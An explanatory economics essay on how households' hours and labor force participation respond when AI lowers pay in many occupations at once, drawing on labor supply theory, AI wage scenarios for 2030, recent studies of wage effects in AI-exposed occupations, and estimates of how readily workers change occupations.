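# How labor supply responds when AI lowers wages in many occupations at once

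## What can a household do when its wage falls?

Labor supply is the amount of paid work that people are willing to do at the wages on offer. Most studies of it look at a tax change, a benefit or a pay rise for one group of workers. Artificial intelligence (AI) could lower pay in many occupations at once by doing part of the work of accountants, translators, programmers and call-center staff. Households that live on that pay would have to decide whether to work more, work less or stop. Their decisions would also affect wages, since people who offer extra hours add to the competition for work and people who leave reduce it. Economic theory does not settle which response dominates, but it does show who can respond in which way and which numbers determine the answer.

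Suppose a couple has one earner, who works 40 hours a week at $25 an hour and brings home $1,000. If her wage drops by 10 percent, to $22.50, and she changes nothing, the couple has $900. She would need to work about 44 and a half hours to get back to $1,000, and she might work some of those extra hours. Her husband could look for a job. She could also try an occupation where pay has held up. Economists call the strength of such moves the occupational mobility elasticity, which is separate from whether people work at all. The couple could buy less or draw on their savings. Or she could decide that $22.50 an hour no longer makes up for the commute, and quit.

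### Who counts as working

US officials track these choices through the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly survey of households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)* counts as employed anyone who did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week. An unemployed person had no work, was available for it, and made at least one active effort to find it in the past four weeks, such as sending an application or calling an employer. Reading job advertisements does not count as an active effort. People on temporary layoff who expect a recall count as unemployed even if they do not search. The employed and the unemployed together make up the labor force, so labor force participation means having a job or actively looking for one. The participation rate is the labor force as a share of civilians aged 16 and over who live outside institutions such as prisons and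 nursing homes.

A laid-off programmer who sends out applications is therefore still participating. She leaves the labor force when she stops applying.

Economists split labor supply into two decisions. The hours margin, or intensive margin, is how many hours employed people work. The participation margin, or extensive margin, is whether people work or look for work. Because of the one-hour rule, a cut in a translator's week from 40 hours to 5 shows up only on the hours margin.

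### Two effects of one wage cut

A wage cut has two opposing effects on how much a worker wants to work. She gives up less pay for each hour she takes off, which gives her a reason to work less (the substitution effect). She is also poorer, and poorer people cut back on most of the things they like, including free time, so she has a reason to work more (the income effect). *Labor Force Participation of Married Women* (Mincer 1962) describes the same two effects for a wage rise and concludes that the direction of the net change in hours "cannot be determined a priori".

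The Slutsky equation puts the two effects together. In the notation of Keane (2011), in *Labor Supply and Taxes*, h stands for hours, w for the wage and N for income that does not come from work:

effect of w on h = (effect of w on h at constant well-being) + h × (effect of N on h)

The first term on the right is the substitution effect, the change in the worker's hours if she were given just enough money to leave her as well off as before the cut. The second term is the income effect, which includes her hours, h, as a factor. Angrist (2024), in *Static Labor Supply*, derives the equation from the amount of money a person needs, on top of her pay, to stay at a given level of well-being. When the wage falls slightly, that amount rises by the wage cut times her hours. A cut of a dollar an hour costs a 40-hour worker $40 a week and a 10-hour worker $10.

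Now multiply the whole equation by w/h. The first two terms become elasticities, meaning the percentage change in hours for a one percent change in the wage. The last becomes w × (effect of N on h), which is the change in a person's earnings when she gets one more dollar from somewhere else. The economist John Pencavel named this the marginal propensity to earn. It is normally negative, because people with more money from elsewhere work less. The result is

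uncompensated elasticity = compensated elasticity + marginal propensity to earn

The uncompensated (or Marshallian) elasticity includes both the substitution effect and the income effect, and in this simple setting it measures the response we would observe. The compensated (or Hicksian) elasticity excludes the income effect.

Suppose a worker earns $1,000 for a 40-hour week and her compensated elasticity is 0.3, close to the simple average of 0.31 that Keane calculates across the studies he examines. If her marginal propensity to earn is −0.1, an extra $100 from elsewhere lowers her earnings by $10, and her uncompensated elasticity is 0.2. A 10 percent wage cut then lowers her hours by 2 percent, to 39.2, and her weekly pay falls to $882. If the propensity is instead −0.5, her uncompensated elasticity is −0.2, so the same cut raises her hours by 2 percent, to 40.8, and her pay falls to $918.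 Both values are plausible. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2015) estimates a lifetime propensity of −0.11 from Swedish lottery winners, while *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2024) finds that American winners' households cut earnings by about 50 cents per extra dollar.

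She ends up with less money either way. In the second case, her longer week wins back $18 of the $100 she would otherwise have lost. More generally, people in this model may work longer when pay falls, but they do not earn back all the income they lost. As Keane explains, again following Pencavel, the propensity lies between 0 and −1 as long as people who get richer want both more free time and more things to buy. The compensated elasticity cannot be negative. The uncompensated elasticity is the sum of the two, so it stays above −1, which is roughly the value at which extra hours would make up the whole loss.

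The same arithmetic applies when AI only slows a wage's growth, but "working more" then means working more than one would have without AI. Modelers usually report AI's effects against a no-AI path, the course that wages or output would have taken without it. Suppose pay would have risen by 10 percent over a decade but instead stays flat. A worker with an elasticity of −0.2 would have cut her hours by about 2 percent in response to the raise. Without it, her hours and pay stay the same, so she works about 2 percent more than she would have on the no-AI path.

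### Why hours can rise while participation falls

The reservation wage is the lowest wage at which a person would choose to work. *Labour Supply* (Blundell and MaCurdy, 1999) defines it as the wage equal to the value she puts on the first hour of free time she would give up, given what she has to live on without a job.

When wages fall, a person who lives alone and isn't working loses no income. Eissa and Hoynes (2006), in *Behavioral Responses to Taxes*, apply this reasoning to the earned income tax credit, a US subsidy to the pay of low earners. The credit doesn't change the income of a single parent without a job, but it makes having a job more attractive, so it can only draw such parents into work. For parents who already work, in the range where the credit acts as a plain wage subsidy, it could raise or lower hours.

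A wage cut has the opposite effect. It makes a job less attractive and leaves life without a job unchanged, so some people leave work and nobody enters. Waters (2020) gives the matching result for a tax on earnings in *Public policy design, labour supply, and estimation*. In the simple model, the tax unambiguously lowers the probability of working, but its effect on hours is unclear. This is because the income effect is multiplied by hours worked, h, so at zero hours it is zero and only the substitution effect is left.

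So the two margins can move in opposite directions. Picture 100 people who each work 40 hours at $25, three of whom have reservation wages somewhere between $22.50 and $25. When the wage falls to $22.50, those three leave, and let the other 97 go up to 40.8 hours. Hours per worker rise by 2 percent, employment falls by 3 percent, and total hours fall by about 1 percent. "People are working more" and "people are leaving" are both true here, of different people. (In the barest version of the model, someone close to her reservation wage would work only an hour or two a week, which hardly anyone does. Commuting and child care cost nearly as much for a short week as for a long one, so people tend to quit from 20 or 30 hours instead of tapering off.)

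Any new workers have to be people whose other income has fallen. A reservation wage depends on what a person has to live on without a job, and for a married person that includes the partner's pay. Mincer treated the family as a single decision-maker with pooled income, and pointed out that a change in one member's income may change another member's hours. The husband in the couple above may take a job because his wife's pay fell. Economists call this the added worker effect, and the term also covers a partner who already has a job and works more hours. Lost wealth can have the same result. For example, a retiree whose savings have shrunk may accept a wage he turned down a year earlier.

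A broad fall in wages complicates the husband's decision. His family is poorer, which lowers his reservation wage, but the job he would take probably pays less too. Mincer's equation for married women separates these two effects, with one coefficient on the husband's income (which Mincer expected to be negative) and another on the wife's own wage (whose sign he left to the data). He also insisted on distinguishing unpaid work at home from both paid work and leisure. If a woman's market wage falls, she may cook and look after the children more, and the family may buy fewer meals and less child care. Her paid hours then fall, but she gains no leisure.

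### Lasting and passing cuts

In the example with 39.2 and 40.8 hours, the wage fell permanently. If the worker knows that her pay will recover next year, she can work less now, live on savings, and work more when her pay is higher. Her lifetime wealth has hardly changed, so she has little reason to work more to make up for lost income. The Frisch elasticity measures the response to such a temporary, anticipated wage change. It is the largest of the three elasticities, followed by the compensated and then the uncompensated elasticity.

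The gap can be wide enough to flip the sign. Keane works with a standard utility function that has two parameters: γ, for how quickly extra hours become unpleasant, and η, a negative number for how quickly extra consumption loses its value. For a worker with no income besides her pay, the formulas are

- Frisch elasticity = 1/γ
- compensated elasticity = 1/(γ − η)
- marginal propensity to earn = η/(γ − η)
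- uncompensated elasticity = (1 + η)/(γ − η)

Fitting these to the second worker above, who has a compensated elasticity of 0.3 and a propensity of −0.5, gives an η of about −1.67, a γ of about 1.67, and a Frisch elasticity of 0.6. She would work about 6 percent less during a temporary 10 percent wage cut, but 2 percent more if the cut were permanent. To work less during the temporary cut, she needs savings or credit. A worker with neither must live on each month's pay, so she will respond to a temporary cut much as she would to a permanent one.

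Blundell and MaCurdy warn against using the Frisch elasticity to study most tax reforms. Most reforms are one-off, unexpected changes in both current and future take-home pay, and the Frisch elasticity overstates the response to them because it ignores the loss or gain in lifetime wealth. A lasting fall in pay caused by AI looks much more like such a reform than like a slow season, so how people behave in slow seasons is a poor guide to how they would respond to it.

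Workers may anticipate part of an AI wage cut. A programmer who expects her hourly rate to halve in two years has two reasons to work more until then. She is already poorer over her lifetime, and her current rate is high compared with what she will earn later. The life-cycle model therefore predicts long hours in an occupation whose workers expect a wage cut, but these hours are weak evidence of how much they will work afterward.

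### Leaving by choice and finding no job

So far we have assumed that people can work as many hours as they like at the going wage. Eissa and Hoynes state this assumption explicitly. Blundell and MaCurdy defend a milder version, in which people choose their hours by choosing among employers who offer different packages. But many people without a job would take one at the going wage and cannot find one. Someone who refuses to work for $22.50 and someone whom no employer will hire at that wage are both counted as out of the labor force once they have gone four weeks without actively searching. A fall in the participation rate therefore does not by itself show that people turned down lower pay.

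The Bureau of Labor Statistics has interviewers ask people outside the labor force whether they want a job, whether they could have started one last week, when they last searched and why they stopped. Discouraged workers want a job and could take one, and they searched in the past year but not in the past four weeks. They stopped because of their job prospects, such as believing that no work is available to them or that employers think they are too old. Among part-time workers, the Bureau separates those who work part time because business is slack or they could not find full-time work from those who have family or health reasons. Among the unemployed, it separates job losers from job leavers, who quit and immediately began looking for another job.

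These categories don't separate people by the wage they would accept, because the question about wanting a job doesn't specify one. A woman who would go back to her old job at $25 but not at $22.50 can truthfully answer that she wants to work, and the interviewer cannot distinguish her from someone who would accept either wage.

### When low pay means long hours

If the income effect is stronger than the substitution effect, hours rise as the wage falls, which economists call a backward-bending supply curve. Textbook graphs put the bend at high wages, where people can afford to take more time off. Mincer cited historical evidence that as American incomes rose, the industrial work week got shorter and the labor force participation of young and old men declined. Hours can also rise as the wage falls at low wages, because a household that needs a certain sum for rent and food has to work more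 when each hour pays less.

Blundell and MaCurdy give an hours equation, based on what economists call Stone-Geary preferences, that contains such a minimum. It has a subsistence need, a maximum number of hours a person could work, and a weight θ between 0 and 1 on free time. Rearranged, it reads

hours = (1 − θ) × maximum hours + θ × (subsistence need − other income) / wage

If the need exceeds other income, the last term is positive and grows as the wage falls. If other income covers the need, the last term is negative and hours fall as the wage falls. The table illustrates this for two people with identical tastes (a maximum of 80 hours a week, θ of 0.5, and a need of $400 a week) who differ only in their other income.

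| Hourly wage | Weekly hours with $100 of other income | Weekly hours with $600 of other income |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | 46 | 36 |
| $20 | 47.5 | 35 |
| $15 | 50 | 33.3 |
| $10 | 55 | 30 |

The person with $600 works fewer hours as pay falls and stops at $2.50 an hour, her reservation wage. The person with $100 has no reservation wage in the ordinary sense, because she cannot live on $100. She works more hours as pay falls until, at $3.75 an hour, she must work all 80 hours to earn the other $300 she needs. People can leave the labor force only if they have something else to live on, such as a partner's pay, a benefit, a pension or savings, so those hurt most by a wage cut may be the least able to quit.

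That is possible in the model, but being very poor does not guarantee it. In *Labor Supply among Homeless Street-Paper Sellers* (2026), researchers offered sellers a randomized bonus of 25 percent per copy. The sellers sold more papers, worked longer hours and came out on more days. If they had been working toward a fixed sum, they would have reached it sooner and gone home. The researchers observed only paper sales, so some sellers may have shifted effort from other ways of making money. And if the sellers expected the bonus to end, they had a reason to work more while it lasted, even if a permanent raise would have led them to work less.

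Men may work fewer hours as their wages rise, but that pattern doesn't apply to everyone. Mincer reported that the labor force participation rate of married American women rose from 5 to 30 percent between 1890 and 1960, while real income per worker tripled. He reasoned that a higher wage leads women to replace unpaid work at home, as well as leisure, with paid work, and that the effect on work at home is probably stronger. If he was right, a fall in women's pay could lead some women to do more unpaid work at home and less paid work, even in families that need the money.

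## Could AI lower wages in many occupations at once, and has it begun to?

In the earlier examples, a couple lost 10 percent of a wage, and the cause didn't matter. AI could cause such a loss by taking over part of people's work, which reduces the demand for their labor. But it also makes goods and services cheaper to produce, which tends to raise pay. The average wage can therefore rise or fall, even if pay falls in the occupations where AI takes over the most work.

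### How automation changes the average wage

Economists usually model automation one task at a time. In these models, a person or a machine can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Suppose a law firm pays a paralegal $100 to review a contract, and an AI system can do it for $64. The firm stops paying the paralegal for reviews and pays the owners of the computers instead. Its clients save up to $36 per review and spend it on other things, many of which people still have to produce. There may also be new work, such as checking the system's reviews.

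The effect on workers depends on the size of the saving. If the system cost $98, the paralegal would still lose $100 worth of work, but clients would have only $2 more to spend. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" automation because it displaces people without making the economy much richer.

The average wage equals output per worker times the labor share, which is the part of total income that goes to workers. With output of $100,000 per worker and a labor share of 60 percent, the average wage is $60,000. If automation raises output to $110,000 per worker and lowers the labor share to 56 percent, the average wage rises to $61,600. If the labor share drops to 50 percent instead, the average wage falls to $55,000, even though output per worker has risen.

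### Why the supply of capital matters

The law firm now needs more computing capacity. When thousands of firms need more, they bid up the prices of chips, electricity and buildings, and the owners of those resources collect part of what automation saves.

In a competitive economy, firms' cost savings end up as either higher pay or a higher return to capital. Caselli and Manning showed in 2019 that technical change cannot lower the average wage if the supply of capital is perfectly elastic, meaning that investors will provide any amount at the same return. Since the return to capital then doesn't rise, workers as a group receive all the savings.

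Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, work out what happens when capital is slower to arrive. To a first approximation,

change in average wage = cost saving − 2/3 × change in the price of capital

Here the cost saving is a percentage of total pay, and the price of capital is the yearly rent on one unit. The factor is 2/3 because, before AI, capital receives 40 percent of income and labor 60 percent.

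In the middle scenario, AI performs 12 percent of the economy's tasks by 2030, and the saving is about 5.4 percent of pay. With perfectly elastic capital, the average wage would end up 5.5 percent above the no-AI path. The model instead assumes that each 1 percent rise in the price of capital increases its supply by 3 percent. The price then rises by 4.6 percent and the wage by only 1.9 percent. (The formula gives 2.4 percent for the wage, but 1.9 percent is the model's exact solution.) If the price of capital rose by more than about 8 percent, the average wage would fall below the no-AI path.

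The paper also gives a formula for the break-even point, the elasticity of capital supply below which AI lowers the average wage. In the middle scenario, the break-even point is about 1.3, well below the assumed elasticity of 3. But if AI saved only a third as much on each task and nothing else changed, the break-even point would rise to about 5.5 and the average wage would fall. So a mediocre technology can be worse for the average worker than an excellent one, if it is just good enough for firms to adopt it widely.

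Nobody has measured the elasticity of capital supply for an AI boom. Korinek and colleagues use 3, half of a published long-run estimate, and say this is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose a high value because much of the new capital is computing equipment, which investors around the world finance and which takes a year or two to build. If the supply of chips or power plants is harder to expand than they assume, the average wage is at more risk than their main results suggest.

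### What three scenarios imply for pay in 2030

Korinek and colleagues describe three scenarios for the US economy in a working paper published by the AI developer Anthropic's own institute, but they don't assign probabilities to them. They divide jobs into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62 percent of American workers, and all others. In all three scenarios, AI directly affects only the cognitive occupations. By 2030 it performs 4 percent of the economy's tasks in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does nine-tenths of those tasks without a worker and creates no new tasks for people.

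Without AI, wages in the model would grow by 1.67 percent a year, or about 10.5 percent between 2024 and 2030. The lower half of the table uses that figure to convert the results into changes from 2024.

| Wage in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compared with the no-AI path** | | | |
| Average | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
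| All other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| **Compared with 2024** | | | |
| Average | +11% | +13% | +21% |
| Cognitive occupations | +11% | +10% | −2% |
| All other occupations | +12% | +17% | +48% |

The average wage rises in all three scenarios. Cognitive workers earn less than in 2024 only in the extreme scenario, and the drop is 2 percent. Most of their 11.5 percent loss is raises they would otherwise have received. An accountant in that scenario would earn about what she did six years earlier, while an electrician's pay would have risen by nearly half.

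These averages cover only people with jobs. In the extreme scenario the unemployment rate reaches 11.9 percent, and 17.9 percent among cognitive workers. Total labor income is therefore only 0.5 percent above the no-AI path, although the average wage is 9.7 percent above it.

How much of the damage comes through lower pay rather than lost jobs depends on how quickly employers adjust wages. The baseline assumes that half of the gap between the actual and market-clearing cognitive wage closes each year. If wages adjusted at once, cognitive pay in the extreme scenario would end up 42 percent below the no-AI path, with almost no extra unemployment. If only a tenth of the gap closed each year, cognitive pay would be 2.8 percent above that path, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. The authors found no agreed value for the speed of adjustment. It matters a great deal for households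 because people can respond to lower pay by working longer hours only if they still have a job.

The average wage falls when capital is scarcer. With an elasticity of 1 instead of 3, it ends up 1.6 percent below the no-AI path in the substantial scenario and 9.2 percent below it in the extreme one, which would leave average pay in 2030 roughly where it was in 2024. In a mixed case with scarce capital, AI is as capable and widespread as in the substantial scenario but displaces people as thoroughly as in the extreme one. Output rises by 7.2 percent, while labor income falls by 4.3 percent of GDP. Since workers receive about 60 percent of GDP without AI, they lose around 7 percent of their income.

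The model leaves out several things that could make the results worse for workers. It has no robots, so it assumes manual jobs are safe. A displaced office worker who finds a manual job immediately earns the full wage there, although people who change occupation after losing a job usually take a pay cut. Falling incomes also cannot reduce spending and lead to further job losses. Separately, the model fixes the size of the labor force, so households cannot respond by leaving it. However, it also leaves out productivity growth in tasks that machines already did before AI, which could support both growth and the labor share.

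### An argument that automation should raise pay

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, are more optimistic about the average wage. They prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale (where doubling both capital and labor doubles output), the labor share that maximizes wages depends only on the amount of capital per worker. If the labor share is above that level, automation raises the average wage because output grows by more than enough to offset workers' smaller share.

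They estimate that the labor share is too high in this sense in all twelve rich countries they examine. Using U.S. data from 1954 to 2019, they estimate that a one percent fall in the labor share (for example, from 60 to 59.4 percent of income) raises the average wage by 2.4 percent. They attribute about 16 percent of U.S. real wage growth over those years to the falling labor share.

For wages to rise by 2.4 percent with each one percent fall in the labor share, output per hour has to rise by about 3.4 percent. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, output rises by only about 1.2 percent for the same fall, and in the extreme one by about 1 percent. The two papers differ mainly on the size of this output gain. Autor and Kausik infer it from past data, whereas Korinek and colleagues derive it from assumptions about how much AI saves on each task and how much capital investors supply.

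The problem with the inference from past data is that its conclusion depends on whether we count capital in dollars or thousands of dollars. In Autor and Kausik's formula, the output gain depends on the logarithm of capital per hour worked. If capital is, say, $200 per hour, the logarithm is 5.3. If we count the same capital as 0.2 thousand dollars, the logarithm is −1.6, and with their other estimates unchanged, a falling labor share would lower the wage. I therefore put little weight on the 2.4 percent figure, though this problem doesn't affect the theorem.

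The theorem also assumes competition. If the labor share fell because firms gained market power, Autor and Kausik would expect wages to fall too. Their result concerns only average pay, so pay could still fall in some sectors.

### What has happened to pay since 2022

Most studies of AI's effect on pay so far compare occupations. Researchers score each occupation by how many of its tasks AI can do, or by how much people use AI for them, and check whether pay in high-scoring occupations has lagged behind pay in others since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

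In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) compare occupations within the same industry and year, in American industries that rely on office and professional work, such as finance and information. They adjust for how easily people can do each job from home. In government wage data, median real pay in an occupation near the top of the AI exposure ranking (the 90th percentile) had fallen by 4.9 percent by 2025 relative to one near the bottom (the 10th). They detect no change in employment.

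Pay for new positions has dropped further. Using data from online professional profiles and job postings up to June 2026, the same researchers find a relative decline of 10.8 percent in starting wages and 8.7 percent in advertised wages. This makes sense, because it is easier for employers to offer new hires less than to cut the pay of existing staff. By 2026 the decline in starting wages was about 7.5 percent for junior positions and 3.2 percent for mid-level ones, while the 1.8 percent estimate for senior positions was not statistically significant. People over 40 in junior positions saw declines at least as large as those of their younger colleagues.

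The direction of these results is more certain than their size. Without the statistical weights that make high- and low-exposure occupations more alike, the estimate from government data shrinks to about a quarter of its value, though it stays negative. The starting-wage figures also rely partly on the data provider's own estimates, but advertised wages, which do not rely on them, fell too.

Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, report a similar gap in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026). They measure exposure by what people use Anthropic's Claude for. They find "a 6.7% decline in real wage growth" in high-exposure occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment, using data on 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They put the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* describes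 the result as a loss of 6.7 percentage points of wage growth. The dollar figure suggests a third reading, that pay is 6.7 percent lower than it would have been, because $28 billion is about $4,800 per worker, or 6.7 percent of a $72,000 salary.

Only 11 occupations count as highly exposed in that study, among them computer programmers, customer service representatives and financial analysts. Anything else that affected a few of them after 2023, such as a slump in technology hiring, could produce much of the result. The subgroup estimates are even less reliable. Edlich and Slok report a 24.3 percent decline for service workers and 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter, but each estimate must rest on very few of the 11 occupations. Axios also points out that data center construction has increased demand for electricians and builders, who are in the low-exposure group, so some of the gap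 may come from their raises.

Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, find slower wage growth but no fall in wages. The two Federal Reserve economists use the CPS to measure how much individuals' hourly pay changed over 12 months. Before 2023, pay grew about 0.8 percentage points a year faster for workers whose occupations were one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) more exposed to AI. Since then, that advantage has shrunk by about half, to 0.4 points.

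Differences in what the studies measure may partly explain why this result differs from Azar and colleagues'. Ahn and Carollo measure the raises of people who had a job both times, most of whom stayed with their employer, so they would largely miss lower pay for newcomers. They also include all industries, and so compare programmers with cooks and janitors as well as with other office workers. The studies still disagree about pay in new jobs. Ahn and Carollo find that highly exposed workers who changed jobs continued to get larger raises than other job changers, whereas Azar and colleagues find falling pay in new positions. Since fewer exposed workers now change jobs, those who still do may have unusually good offers.

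*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025) cites four studies that found limited or no significant effects of AI adoption on the labor market, including one by Humlum and Vestergaard. The paper's own wage results come from a small sample and are noisy.

### Hours, hiring and participation

Exposed workers' hours have fallen slightly relative to other people's, whereas they should have risen if these workers were putting in longer hours to make up for lower pay. Ahn and Carollo find that workers in more exposed occupations have long worked more hours, by about 40 minutes a week for each standard deviation of exposure, but that this difference has narrowed by about 8 minutes since 2023. Dominski and Lee compare the winter of 2022–23 with that of 2024–25 and also find shorter hours in main jobs where exposure is higher, along with lower employment and higher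 unemployment. They find some evidence that more people hold second jobs, as one would expect if workers were trying to replace lost income.

None of this measures how much people want to work. Employers may simply be offering fewer hours, and Ahn and Carollo read their results as a sign of weaker demand. The labor supply response is also small. With the uncompensated elasticities of 0.2 and −0.2 from the first section, a 5 percent pay cut would shorten or lengthen a 40-hour week by 24 minutes, respectively, and a minor cut in hours by employers would hide that change.

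The clearest change is in hiring. Between late 2022 and May 2026, the unemployment rate rose by 1.4 percentage points among workers in the most exposed occupations, where AI can help with at least three-quarters of the tasks, and by about 0.4 points in the two least exposed of Ahn and Carollo's four groups combined. Unemployed people in the most exposed group took longer to find work, while the rate at which employed people lost their jobs barely diverged between groups. Job-finding rates for exposed workers have recently begun to recover.

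Azar and colleagues find that the rate at which workers move between employers fell by 2.8 percentage points more in highly exposed jobs than in less exposed ones, a difference equal to 29 percent of the earlier rate. Workers with fewer outside offers have less leverage over pay. They also find that whether workers leave now depends less on what their employer pays, which lets firms hold wages down without losing as many workers. If so, pay could fall in exposed occupations even where AI has replaced little work.

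Azar and colleagues find no increase in workers leaving a job without starting another within 90 days. That group includes both people who are searching and people who have given up, so a rise in one could offset a fall in the other. Ahn and Carollo exclude people outside the labor force from their main analysis because many report no occupation and so can't be given an exposure score. A graduate who can't find a first job and stops looking would not count as an exposed worker in such data, even if AI was the reason. There is no sign yet of people leaving the labor force because of lower pay, but these studies could easily miss it, and none has data from after June 2026.

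### Why comparing occupations can't reveal a general fall

All of these estimates are differences between more and less exposed workers. A gap of about 6 percent could mean that pay fell by 6 percent in exposed occupations and did not change elsewhere, that it fell by about 11 percent in exposed occupations and 5 percent elsewhere, or that it stayed flat in exposed occupations and rose by 6 percent elsewhere. Researchers subtract whatever happened to everyone in a given year so that they don't mistake inflation or a recession for an effect of AI, but this also removes any effect that AI had on everyone. Azar and colleagues say that their estimates do not capture the aggregate effect.

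The last of these cases closely resembles Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario. Pay for cognitive work ends up 0.3 percent below the no-AI path, pay for other work 5.9 percent above it, and the average wage 2.1 percent above it. Researchers comparing the two groups would estimate that AI had lowered exposed workers' pay by about 6 percent, close to the 4.9 and 6.7 percent estimated for recent years, even though almost all of that gap comes from the other group's gains.

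A comparison between occupations can also miss a fall in wages. If displaced office workers take other jobs and push down pay there too, the gap narrows as the fall in pay spreads. In the long run of Korinek and colleagues' model, once everyone has moved, all workers earn the same wage, so there is no gap whether AI has raised or lowered that wage.

Detecting a general fall in wages due to AI would require comparing actual wages with what people would have earned without AI, which nobody can observe. Economy-wide figures are of limited help. Axios reports that American wages have stopped outpacing inflation after doing so for a few years. AI may have contributed to that, but a rise in prices unrelated to AI would have the same effect.

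## How does a fall in many occupations differ from a fall in one?

Suppose a translator earns $25 an hour and could earn $24 as an editor. If only translators' pay falls by 10 percent, to $22.50, she can become an editor and lose $1 an hour instead of $2.50. If editors' pay also falls by 10 percent, to $21.60, moving would lower her pay further. She can keep translating for $22.50, perhaps for more or fewer hours, or she can stop working.

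Economists use the term "labor supply elasticity" for two things. The occupational mobility elasticity measures how readily people switch occupations, such as from translator to editor, when the pay gap between them changes. The elasticity of total labor supply measures how much the total amount of work changes when pay changes in every occupation. People might switch occupations over tiny differences in pay but work almost as much as before when all pay falls.

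### How easily people change occupation

Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, places 306 American occupations in a three-dimensional space of cognitive, manual and interpersonal skill. The coordinates come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each job requires. An economist's work is 79 percent cognitive, 7 percent manual and 14 percent interpersonal, and an electrical engineer's is 73, 19 and 8 percent. A licensed practical nurse's is further away, at 52, 26 and 22 percent. People who would do well in one occupation would usually do well in nearby ones too, so a small difference in pay is enough to make them move. Distant occupations are less substitutable, so it takes a larger difference in pay to draw people into them.

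Fan estimates the strength of these moves from the spread of robots, machinery and ordinary software that began in the mid-1980s. Pay fell in the occupations where machines could do the most, and Fan compares that fall with shifts in employment between 1980 and 2000. If all occupations were equally close to one another, the elasticity would be 3.12, meaning that when pay in one occupation falls by 1 percent relative to the rest, its employment falls by about 3 percent. When the estimate allows some occupations to be closer than others, the elasticity across skills is only 1.10. Among occupations that rely on the same skill, it is 4.8 for cognitive work, 4.4 for interpersonal work and 2.1 for manual work.

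An economist can therefore change jobs fairly easily, but mostly into other work that AI can do. Fan had ChatGPT judge 19,200 tasks, and it classed about a third as ones generative AI could potentially perform without a person. These include 86 percent of an economist's tasks and 71 percent of an electrical engineer's, but only 8 percent of a practical nurse's.

These elasticities may overstate how readily people change jobs. Fan measures each occupation's share of employment, so the machinists' share falls whether a machinist retires early or becomes a truck driver. It also falls when fewer young people become machinists. Some of the apparent movement between occupations could be people leaving work, which we need to keep separate from changing occupations.

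### How much of the loss workers escape by moving

When employers want fewer people in an occupation, some of its workers leave, and those who stay lose less pay than they would have if everyone had stayed. The pass-through is the fraction of that potential loss that remains:

pass-through = labor demand elasticity / (labor demand elasticity + mobility elasticity)

The labor demand elasticity in this formula measures how much employers shift toward an occupation when its pay falls by 1 percent relative to others. Fan takes its value, 1.34, from earlier research. With that value and a mobility elasticity of 3.12, the pass-through is 30 percent.

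Fan shows why the pattern of losses matters using an imaginary economy with four equally large occupations, two cognitive and two manual. The table combines that example with the estimates above. In each case, demand falls enough to cut pay by 10 percent if nobody switched occupations.

| Who loses demand | Mobility elasticity | Fall in their pay |
|---|---|---|
| One cognitive occupation, while the other gains | 4.8 | 2.2% |
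| Both cognitive occupations, while the manual ones gain | 1.1 | 5.5% |
| All four occupations | 0 | 10% |

Workers switch occupations because of differences in pay. If pay falls by the same percentage in every occupation, relative pay doesn't change, so nobody switches in response and wages remain lower by the full amount.

The zero in the table also reflects the assumption in Fan's static model that each worker supplies one unit of labor to one occupation and can't work longer, cut back or quit. If workers could, the right number for a fall in all four occupations would be the elasticity of total labor supply, which Fan didn't set out to measure. Neither 3.12 nor 1.10 is an estimate of it.

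Across the 306 real occupations, most of which mix several skills, the pass-through ranges from about 20 to 50 percent. It averages 35 percent for the earlier automation and 37 percent for AI. Workers whose relative pay falls by a third because of automation recover about 20 percent of the loss by changing occupations. When AI causes an equally large loss, they recover about 27 percent, because cognitive skills carry over more easily from job to job. If all occupations were equally close, workers would recover 30 percent.

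The AI figures are projections, though. Fan assumes that a given level of exposure to AI will lower an occupation's pay as much as the same level of exposure to automation did between 1980 and 2010. People also had decades to adjust to automation. When Fan simulates AI reaching the same scale by 2030, moves between occupations at first absorb less than a third of the change in demand, compared with two-thirds over the whole period since 1985.

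### How losses spread to other occupations

A displaced translator who becomes an editor competes with existing editors, which lowers their pay even if AI can't edit. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, call these spillovers ripple effects. They simulate an economy with three occupations, two of which workers treat as close substitutes. When machines become 10 percent more productive in one of these two, and replace workers faster than cheaper output creates new demand, relative pay in that occupation falls. Pay in the other, where machines haven't improved, also lags behind pay in the third occupation.

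Carpena and Galle then use the model to estimate how large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, affect nine broad American occupations. Real pay rises in all nine, by between 3.5 percent for scientific technicians and 4.8 percent for mechanics and transport workers. The technicians' share of employment falls by 2.5 percent. Because people in this model change occupations so readily, employment shifts and the differences in pay stay small.

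Fan's results are less reassuring, partly because the two papers group occupations differently. Carpena and Galle sort occupations into routine and non-routine work, which puts clerical staff with machine operators, and managers with mechanics. They estimate an elasticity of 5.3 for moves within each group and 3.4 for moves between groups. In their model, a clerk can therefore move into machine operation more easily than into management. For AI, the divide between cognitive and manual work probably matters more, because AI exposure mostly follows it. Fan's grouping reflects that divide, so Carpena and Galle likely understate how unequal the effects on pay would be.

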